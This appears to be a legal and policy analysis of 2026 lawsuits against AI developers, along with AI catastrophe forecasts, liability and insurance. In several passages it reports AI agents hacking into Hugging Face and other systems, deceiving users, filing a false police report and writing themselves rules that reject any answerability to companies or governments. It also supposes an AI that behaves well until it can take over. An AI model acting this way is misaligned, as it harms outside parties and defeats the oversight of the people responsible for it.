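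Section 1714.46 removes one defense but does not make a company liable for everything its AI does. OpenAI can still dispute causation and whether it could have foreseen the harm. The word "knowingly" in the anti-hacking law is another obstacle for LASST. OpenAI knew it was testing agents' hacking skills, which is different from knowing that they would attack an outside company. Because section 1714.46 refers to harm "to the plaintiff," OpenAI could also argue that the injured party was Hugging Face.

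Liu reports that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI could obey the order and keep building more capable models. The company called the break-in serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit."

### Eight states and self-improving models

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state courts. Their attorneys general, who come from both parties, accuse the company of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, according to Reuters' account in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, coached teenagers and others to harm themselves, and helped people plan mass shootings.

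The states want damages, penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some also want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly took unlawfully from minors. Although the lawsuits are mainly about young users, the states also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

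The states connect child safety to self-improving AI through OpenAI's control over its products and its honesty about them. They don't claim that a self-improving model has injured a child. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes the Kansas filing, in which Attorney General Kris Kobach described agents that hacked other companies, deceived their users and wrote themselves instructions saying they no longer answered to "corporations or governments." The implied argument is that a company unable to stop its chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide should not build systems that design their own successors. Internal warnings that OpenAI ignored could support both parts of the case.

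The argument is reasonable as a judgment about OpenAI, but judges generally fit an injunction to the violation the plaintiff has proved. If the states prove that OpenAI deceived parents, a judge can order accurate advertising and age checks. To restrict research on self-improving models, the states would probably have to prove that the research itself is unlawful or threatens the public. Injuries to teenagers don't prove that, although they may make a judge more willing to consider the states' case.

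OpenAI's spokesperson said that no system is perfect, that the company had added protections for younger users, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the industry. Apparently no court had ruled in any of the eight cases by December 4, when *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) analyzed them for other lawyers.

### The November complaint

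Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the broadest lawsuit on November 12 in San Francisco Superior Court, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies. The plaintiffs want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News. Their lawyers include Whitmer of LASST and Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

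Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with harm that has already happened. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the nonprofits list an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall around Georgia's vote counts. They then argue that the companies don't fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them, and that the danger will grow as the systems become more capable. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the nonprofits say the risk could increase further as companies use AI to develop its successors with less human involvement.

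The incidents are good evidence that several companies have failed to control their agents. They are weaker evidence of how large a future disaster could be, because even the worst incident did limited damage. The nonprofits rely on the companies' own predictions to explain why a judge should worry about an incident like a bypassed paywall.

The nonprofits sue under the Unfair Competition Law and use other California laws to show that the companies' practices are unlawful or unfair. The most straightforward example is unauthorized access to computers, which LASST had already used against OpenAI.

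A public nuisance claim is more ambitious. California defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and a nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people. Public nuisance cases traditionally involved things like blocked roads and foul-smelling factories. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous, and made them pay to remove it from older houses. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to hold Johnson & Johnson liable on similar grounds over opioids, partly because a manufacturer loses control of its product after selling it.

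That objection is weaker against most AI companies. ChatGPT and Claude run on computers that their developers own or rent, so the developers can change or withdraw either product at any time. The objection would be stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download. The nonprofits also have to identify the nuisance. An agent that breaks into hospital systems would interfere with public health, but it's less clear that training a model does so before the model has done anything.

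The nonprofits also rely on the state's frontier AI policy, set out in Senate Bill 53. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

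A court may find a practice "unfair" if it conflicts with a policy that the legislature has written into a statute. LawAI thinks the Unfair Competition Law could similarly help enforce another California AI statute that has no enforcement clause of its own, though it expects the attorney general to decide whether to use the law this way. Senate Bill 53 helps the nonprofits because it treats catastrophic risk as a real public concern. It also helps the companies because the legislature considered that risk and required publication and reporting rather than a halt to development.

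None of the companies had publicly answered these arguments when the suit appeared. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately respond.

### Why the companies' own words can come in

The nonprofits quote Altman's prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." They also quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Elon Musk on "civilization destruction." At the Musk trial, the judge would not let Stuart Russell repeat other people's estimates of the probability of extinction, partly because they were hearsay.

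Hearsay rules in both federal and California courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it. The lack of cross-examination isn't unfair to OpenAI, because the statements are its own and it can call its executives to explain what they meant. The speaker also doesn't need firsthand knowledge or a method to support their claim. If the nonprofits use a warning only to show that a company knew of a danger, they don't have to prove that the warning was true.

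But the rule doesn't cover everything in the complaint. Amodei's 25 percent figure is usable against Anthropic, but it is hearsay if the nonprofits offer it against Google as proof of the danger. The nonprofits also quote Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence, which is older than OpenAI. They sued only companies, and OpenAI could argue that Altman wasn't speaking for it because it didn't exist yet. In Florida's case, the warning would count against Altman personally because he is a defendant. Florida has a similar difficulty with its quotations from Jacob Coxon, who had already left OpenAI, though the state could call him as a witness.

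The best statement for this purpose may be one Anthropic made in a filing for its stock offering two days before the lawsuit. It wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry may be able to underwrite. This was an official company statement, so its source is not in dispute. But companies preparing to sell shares list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, and the statement describes the possible size of a loss, not its likelihood.

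Amodei has not shown how he arrived at a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly," and that phrase could mean many things short of extinction. A judge may admit the figure but give it little weight. The nonprofits would probably need experts to explain why the companies' fears are justified, and those experts would have to defend their methods. They would testify before a judge, because plaintiffs have no right to a jury under California's Unfair Competition Law. Without jurors who might be frightened, there is less reason to exclude testimony about extinction.

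### Standing through diverted work

Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. LASST likewise says it spent staff time and money on the Hugging Face incident.

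Organizations that sue can rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The insurer Aetna had a policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside its network, and the association's staff spent about 200 hours advising doctors and responding to the policy. California's Supreme Court held that this staff time could count as a loss. To qualify, an organization must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and the practice it challenges must threaten that mission. Time or money spent on suing, or on preparing to sue, doesn't count.

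Public Citizen, a general consumer group founded in 1971, can probably show most easily that AI diverted its staff from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to campaign about AI, so a defendant could argue that addressing the risk of rogue agents is its normal work. LASST could have similar trouble, and it will need to separate what it spent responding to the break-in from what it spent preparing the case. The November suit may survive even if some plaintiffs drop out, since one plaintiff with standing can be enough.

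The attorneys general don't have this problem, because their states' laws authorize them to sue on the public's behalf.

Nonprofits would find it much harder to establish standing in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about abortion pills, the US Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes. A group whose only injury is the time its staff spent responding to AI risk would probably lose on that ground. An individual who fears extinction has a different problem with standing, because everyone else is in the same danger.

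Tamlyn Hunt, acting without a lawyer, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could demonstrate the safety measures it had itself called for, as Hunt explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The court dismissed the complaint in September 2025. Several of the decisions listed with *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2025) hold that neither broad concern nor expertise in a subject gives someone standing. Hunt filed a new version and asked for an emergency order, and the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

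This difference helps explain why the 2026 plaintiffs chose state courts and state law. The companies would gain little by moving the nonprofits' cases to federal court and contesting standing there, because a federal judge who found no standing would have to send the case back to state court.

### How likely the future harm has to be

An injunction prevents future harm, so a plaintiff has to show a real threat that the harm will happen or recur, and past harm alone is not enough. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts that anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

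The nonprofits have a strong answer on unauthorized access because it has happened repeatedly, at more than one company, and a judge could reasonably expect more of it. They have no such history to cite for extinction. They will presumably argue that both dangers come from the same failure of control, and that a judge who waits for better proof of the larger one may be too late to do anything.

American law gives that argument some support. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste dump and remove the waste, although no disaster had occurred. Experts had testified that chemicals could leak into the groundwater or mix and explode. The court found future harm highly probable. A concurring judge, Howard Ryan, would have accepted a lower probability when the possible harm is severe.

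Ryan's approach suits the nonprofits well, but it becomes hard to control when the possible loss is everyone. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is equivalent, on average, to

8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000 deaths.

By that arithmetic, almost any probability above zero could justify almost any order, so a judge would need some assurance that the probability is more than a guess. In Wilsonville, experts could explain how particular chemicals react and how water moves through soil. AI researchers can point to agents that deceive their supervisors, but they can't yet explain in comparable detail how that could lead to extinction.

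The breadth of the requested order makes the nonprofits' case harder. The break-ins could justify an injunction that prohibits unauthorized access, requires better containment during tests, or perhaps bans hacking exercises without outside supervision. To justify freezing all new models, the nonprofits have to show that no narrower order would work. Their best argument is that the companies admit they can't reliably control their systems, so an order merely to control them might be impossible to obey.

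### Whether a judge could supervise a freeze

San Francisco's Superior Court has already restrained OpenAI once in 2026. In April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered it to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked for several weeks, after his ex-girlfriend said he had used the chatbot to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes the order. Anyone at OpenAI could check whether the account was locked. The orders in the newer lawsuits would require more judgment:

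| Plaintiff | Order sought | What the judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| LASST | No entry into others' systems without permission | What the agents did, and whether they had permission |
| Florida | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | Who approves them, and by what standard |
| Eight states | No self-improving models unless they are aligned with human values | Which values, how to test for them, and how much AI help counts as self-improvement |
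| Four nonprofits | No new models developed or deployed | When an update becomes a new model |

The states' order may be the hardest to apply. A company that risks punishment for disobeying an order needs to know what it forbids, and this one leaves that unclear. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so OpenAI could plausibly say either that all its models help improve themselves or that none do. No accepted test can establish that a model is aligned, and people disagree about human values.

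A complete freeze is easier to enforce, because large training runs use thousands of chips and leave records. But if OpenAI found that a model was encouraging self-harm and retrained it to stop, a strict order might forbid the release of the safer version. The nonprofits could accept an exception for safety fixes, but then someone would have to decide which updates qualify.

They can also point out that judges have supervised larger institutions. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld an order requiring California to reduce crowding in its prisons, after years of oversight with court-appointed experts. A judge could similarly appoint a technical monitor to inspect the companies' training runs. But the prison judges could enforce a numerical limit on inmates as a share of the prisons' capacity. An order based on computing power could also set a numerical limit, but one based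 on human values could not.

### Free speech

The companies can argue that code and a model's answers are speech, and that an order against releasing a model blocks that speech in advance. Courts have given computer code some First Amendment protection but have allowed the government more room to regulate what the code does. In Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, the judge left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

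The nonprofits have a good response for the part of their case about hacking. Breaking into a database is conduct, whatever the agents wrote to one another while doing it. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the US Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore as a nuisance because of prostitution on the premises, even though the closure stopped the sale of books. The nonprofits could similarly argue that they object to what AI systems do, regardless of any opinions in their output. The comparison gives less support to a ban on models that have not yet done anything unlawful.

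Florida's request is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. An order forbidding first-person language would regulate speech directly, and a mandatory warning at every login resembles the disclaimer that a federal judge rejected in California's deepfake law. Uthmeier could reply that the warning corrects misleading advertising. Governments have more freedom to require factual disclosures about products than to require labels on political satire.

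### Whether the question belongs to legislators

Judges in the November case would have to weigh the danger of frontier AI against its uses in medicine, software and defense, and consider what Chinese developers would do in the meantime. They would have only the parties' information on these questions. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked federal judges to cap power companies' carbon emissions as a public nuisance. The US Supreme Court refused because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it noted that judges lack an agency's scientific and economic resources.

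No federal law gives an agency comparable power over frontier AI, so the nonprofits can argue that courts have no agency to defer to. Kobach made much the same point for the states, saying "We are not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). The midterm elections weakened this argument slightly, because the Democrats who won control of Congress have stressed the need to regulate AI.

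California law allows a similar objection. Judges may decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to settle complex economic policy, or when an injunction would be too burdensome to monitor. They also cannot apply it to conduct that the legislature has expressly permitted. The companies will probably cite Senate Bill 53 on both points. The nonprofits can reply that requiring companies to report dangerous incidents doesn't permit them to cause such incidents, and that the legislature deliberately wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly so that judges could deal with unforeseen practices.

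That reply is persuasive about the break-ins, which were probably illegal even before Senate Bill 53, but much less so about training a new model, which no California statute forbids. A judge who agrees with the nonprofits about the danger could still decide that only the legislature can order a freeze, and grant an injunction against unauthorized access instead.

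## How the two kinds of danger differ, and where the line blurs

The nonprofits that want a judge to freeze AI development are asking for protection from a disaster that has not happened, while Derek Mobley and Adam Raine's parents want a remedy for injuries they say have already happened. On the usual view, near-term harms have identifiable victims who can be compensated with money, and researchers can count how often the harms occur while lawyers can trace their cause. Extinction has no past frequency, would leave no survivors to compensate, and would give us no chance to try again. Some of these contrasts hold up better than others.

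### Victims, causes and second tries

Adam Raine left a transcript of his conversations with a chatbot, but the young people whom companies would have hired without AI can't know who they are. Nobody has a good count of them, or of the people chatbots have harmed. OpenAI can estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning, but that doesn't measure how many its chatbot harmed. Workday and OpenAI both deny that their software caused the harm the plaintiffs allege, and the plaintiffs may fail to prove that it did.

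Money is also a poor remedy for some near-term harms, since it can replace a lost salary but not a child who has died. An award after a death still gives other companies a reason to be more careful. People can also learn from such harms. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, investigators could read the agents' logs and senators could hold a hearing. After extinction, there would be no other companies to deter and nobody to learn from the mistake.

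Existential risk from AI also differs in having no past frequency, though people sometimes conclude too much from this. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, a post on an online forum, points out that the base rate of human extinction (how often it has happened) is zero, and argues that any estimate should start from there. But only a species that has survived can consult its record, so the record would show zero whether the past danger had been small or large. The record also covers almost no time in which advanced AI existed. The first nuclear power stations had no history of serious accidents either, and engineers learned to estimate the danger by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable rates for the steps by which AI might kill everyone.

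### Eight million expected deaths

Multiplying the number of deaths by their probability, as a judge in the nonprofits' case might do, also gives a way to compare extinction with more common harms. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected loss is

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000 deaths,

which is nearly seven years of the world's road deaths.

A court that asks whether a harm is more likely than not to happen would give no weight to those eight million deaths. California's Supreme Court used that test in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a case about people who were not ill but whose well water contained chemicals that can cause cancer. The court held that they could normally recover money for their fear of cancer only if they would more likely than not develop it, so someone with a 49 percent chance normally could not. But the court also let them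 claim the cost of medical check-ups without meeting that threshold, so the law sometimes allows compensation for a precaution against an unlikely harm.

Negligence law also uses expected loss. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage. A jury could in principle count eight million expected deaths when it decides whether an AI company was careless. The claim would still fail, because the plaintiff must also have suffered an injury.

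Many people distrust such calculations because the answer depends almost entirely on a probability that somebody has to judge without being able to measure it. American regulators value the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million. Eight million deaths would then be worth about $104 trillion, close to a year of the whole world's output, and Hand's formula would require any effective precaution that costs less, including an end to AI development. The figure falls to $104 billion if the probability is one in a million and rises to about $1,000 trillion if it is one in a hundred.

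The same reasoning can justify opposite policies. If advanced AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, stopping its development would also result in eight million expected deaths.

A more modest argument avoids some of these problems. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, another forum post, argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer similarly told New York's city council that the exact percentage did not matter. That is reasonable for precautions that impose little burden, such as incident reports, but a freeze on all new models would be so disruptive that legislators would want to know whether the chance is 10 percent or one in a million.

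Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI should not guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they say that if they predicted an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would want to see the evidence. They argue that a government must likewise justify restricting people's freedom, and that it cannot do so if the probability is only a guess. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that produces forecasts about AI.

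Their point about justification is good, but a legislature that ignores the estimates still has to decide. If it does nothing, it is acting as though the danger were small or the precautions too expensive. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, replies to an earlier article by Narayanan and Kapoor and objects to their treatment of "speculative" risks as something policymakers can set aside.

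Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims must be falsifiable and compares unfalsifiable ones to religious arguments. Researchers can test some of the steps toward disaster, such as whether agents deceive their supervisors. But if someone forecasts a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2036 and everyone is alive in 2037, the forecast may still have been right.

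### Where the percentages come from

Most estimates come from asking people. The newest large survey of AI researchers is the fourth by AI Impacts, a research group that has run the series since 2016. The researchers answered in December 2024, and the group published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

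The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because a minority gave very large numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

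With so few replies, it matters who chose to answer. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, the 51 percent of respondents who gave at least 10 percent would correspond to only about 34 percent of everyone invited. The bias could also run the other way. AI Impacts thinks people at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less.

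The wording of the questions is a bigger worry. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098, 56 years later, although the two questions are close in meaning. The extinction question seems to be less sensitive to wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who finished the 2023 survey was asked about outcomes like extinction in two different ways, and all four versions of the question produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. Respondents were fairly consistent, but their estimates could still be wrong.

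Researchers also disagree about how much attention the danger deserves. In the same AI Impacts survey, 83 percent said that AI-assisted false information, such as deepfakes, was of substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. A person can take existential risk seriously and still worry more about other harms.

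Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* provides newer estimates from an expert panel surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It asked the panel for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, with separate estimates depending on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

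Older forecasts are even further apart. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts a forecast by nine experts with one from a study of "superforecasters," people with unusually good prediction records. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports a newer estimate from September 2026 by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

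| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | 10% (median) |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Expert panel, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Superforecaster study | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nine forecasters, 2023 | Most of humanity dies | 2200 | 30.5% |
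| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |

The three figures of about 10 percent describe different events, so they do not show agreement. A permanent loss of power might kill nobody, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves more than 7 billion people alive. Different end dates do not explain all of the spread between estimates. If the nine forecasters' 30.5 percent is spread evenly over the years to 2200, about 13 percent falls before 2100, which is about 35 times the 0.38 percent. Individual estimates vary even more. Grey and Segerie list 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 20 percent from Yoshua Bengio.

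The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses and that people's wishes influence them. She thinks the low forecasts are probably closer to the truth, but that the disagreement among forecasts shows how little anyone knows. She seems right that little is known about the exact numbers, but that isn't a reason to think the true chance is low, since it supports an estimate of 0.38 percent no more than one of 30 percent.

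One of the panel's forecasts does pass the more-likely-than-not test. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. California's Senate Bill 53 also sets its threshold for a catastrophe at about 50 deaths, though it counts only certain kinds of incident.

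### Why a lawsuit afterwards comes too late

Liability makes companies careful if they expect to pay for the damage they cause, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a shortcut that creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders can lose only their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $1 billion. If the shortcut saves $2 billion, it is profitable for them, even though the expected damage is 50 times the savings and falls almost entirely on other people.

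Insurance normally narrows this gap, because an insurer charges more for dangerous behavior before anything goes wrong. Anthropic warned investors that insurance may not work for AI in its amended filing of November 10, 2026, which Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits cite. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's registration statement, which says that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company adds that it may be unable to get coverage for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. It also tells investors that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

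The shortage of insurance already affects ordinary lawsuits. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* summarizes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, while the claims against it could run into billions. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money instead. That money might pay for the families' lawsuits but would fall far short of covering a catastrophe.

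### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging companies for a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can afford to compensate, but that could have been much worse, he would let juries add punitive damages, meaning money beyond what the victim lost. Courts normally use these damages to punish outrageous conduct.

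Suppose a developer skips a safety test. This creates a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $500 million in damage, and a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. Since the company will pay only if the smaller accident happens, the punitive award has to be

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion.

A 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion costs the company $100 million on average, so it now has a reason to spend up to that amount on avoiding the catastrophe.

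The award in this example is twenty times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional. The jury would also need the one-in-a-million figure. If the right number were one in 100,000, the award should be $100 billion, and the two sides' experts would argue about the number much as they would about a forecast of extinction. Weil's proposal gives a court an injured plaintiff and a real accident to examine, but the jury would still have to guess the probability.

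The proposal also depends on catastrophic risks producing smaller, related harms first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce "warning shots." If an AI system behaved perfectly until it could take over, there would be no earlier harm for which a jury could award damages. A company might also eliminate small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, so the award would have to reflect how closely the two are connected.

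Near-miss damages depend on a victim who is willing to sue. The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, and the nonprofit that did sue cannot claim damages under the law it used.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his February talk describes insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer that found no insurer for a new model could not legally release it, or perhaps even train it. This would give insurers considerable power over AI development, and they might refuse coverage because they don't understand the risk rather than because it is high.

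At a panel for congressional staff and others in October 2026, speakers discussed a scheme for AI based on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that they had doubts about pricing it because AI changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weakness. Insurers can cover house fires because most houses don't burn on the same day, but if one flaw affected every company's AI agents at once, all the claims would arrive together.

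Under Price-Anderson, the operator of a nuclear power plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do. An operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants.

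Six AI companies could create a fund of the same size by pledging about $2.7 billion each, which the largest could easily afford. They might then watch one another's testing more closely. But capping each company's liability at that amount would leave the public to pay most of the cost of a catastrophe, and would give companies little financial reason to worry about larger losses. The nuclear industry also has strict federal licensing, so insurance is not the main thing keeping reactors safe.

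These schemes could make smaller disasters less likely. They might also make extinction less likely if it has the same causes, but they could not compensate anyone for it.

### Small harms that accumulate

So far the argument has treated an existential catastrophe as a single event, a view Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that such a catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history."

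Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions lead to collapse in four stages. First there is a disturbance, such as a faulty model. It spreads to other systems that depend on the model. The effects feed back and grow. Finally, society crosses a threshold, after which a shock it would once have survived is enough to bring it down. A trading error can spread this way through automated markets, and a power station failure can spread this way through a grid.

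Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch almost everyone. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Witnesses have described smaller versions of each of these to legislators as present harms.

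The scenario explains how such harms might combine, but it doesn't show that they are likely to. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to find the thresholds. Societies recover from a great deal, including wars and depressions, and the accumulative hypothesis needs a reason why they would not recover this time. Her scenario also includes laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens. One such pathogen could cause a decisive catastrophe by itself, so the scenario doesn't isolate the effects of accumulated misinformation and unemployment.

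Experts see some present harms as possible catastrophes. The 272 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* named inequality and unemployment among five risks with more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take practical steps to reduce them. But the study's examples of a catastrophe include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about a third of one percent of America's annual output. A wave of layoffs could cause a loss that large without killing anyone or threatening civilization.

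*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a different argument that requires no collapse. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. That need weakens if AI can do the work. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that collects its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. People might lose all real influence without any AI system rebelling. That could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, and it might happen while living standards were rising.

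Oil-rich countries give the argument some support, because several of their governments can ignore their citizens when they don't depend on taxing them. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them. People could likewise tax AI companies, own shares in them, and use AI advisers to notice when their own influence is shrinking. Kulveit and his colleagues can answer that voting and property rights protect people only while somebody powerful respects those rights.

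The evidence so far can't settle the matter. The jobs missing among young people amount to about 1 percent of employment in the Stanford payroll data, far from an economy that does not need workers. If the argument is correct, though, a union's attempt to limit automation may reduce existential risk more than a kill switch would.

### How climate courts handled future harm

Kasirzadeh compares accumulated AI harms to greenhouse gases, because individual emissions seem trivial but add up to a significant total. Courts have dealt with that problem for about twenty years.

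In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to sue over the federal government's refusal to regulate emissions from new cars. Rising seas were already covering some of the state's coast, and the court expected the loss to continue. New rules for American cars would slow global warming only slightly, but five of the nine justices thought a small reduction in the danger was enough for standing. A state that sued over the combined effect of chatbots on its residents could use the same reasoning.

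The Dutch Supreme Court went further in *Urgenda* (2019). It upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Human rights law requires governments to protect people from a "real and immediate" risk to life. The judges held that a risk can be immediate even if the harm is decades away, as long as the risk directly threatens the people concerned. They also rejected the government's argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter.

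Both courts had evidence that AI litigants lack. Climate scientists have measured rising temperatures and checked their models against what happened, and the Dutch government did not dispute their main findings. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so a court can work out each polluter's share. Damage to public trust has no similar unit, and one deepfake may do more harm than a thousand others.

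Even when a danger can be measured, a court may find it too unlikely to support a claim. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, lives below a glacial lake that climate change has enlarged. He asked German courts to make the energy company RWE pay part of the cost of flood defenses, in proportion to its share of the world's industrial emissions, which was less than half a percent. In May 2025 a court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for a danger to a home on another continent. But it rejected his claim because its experts estimated only about a 1 percent chance that a flood would reach his house within 30 years.

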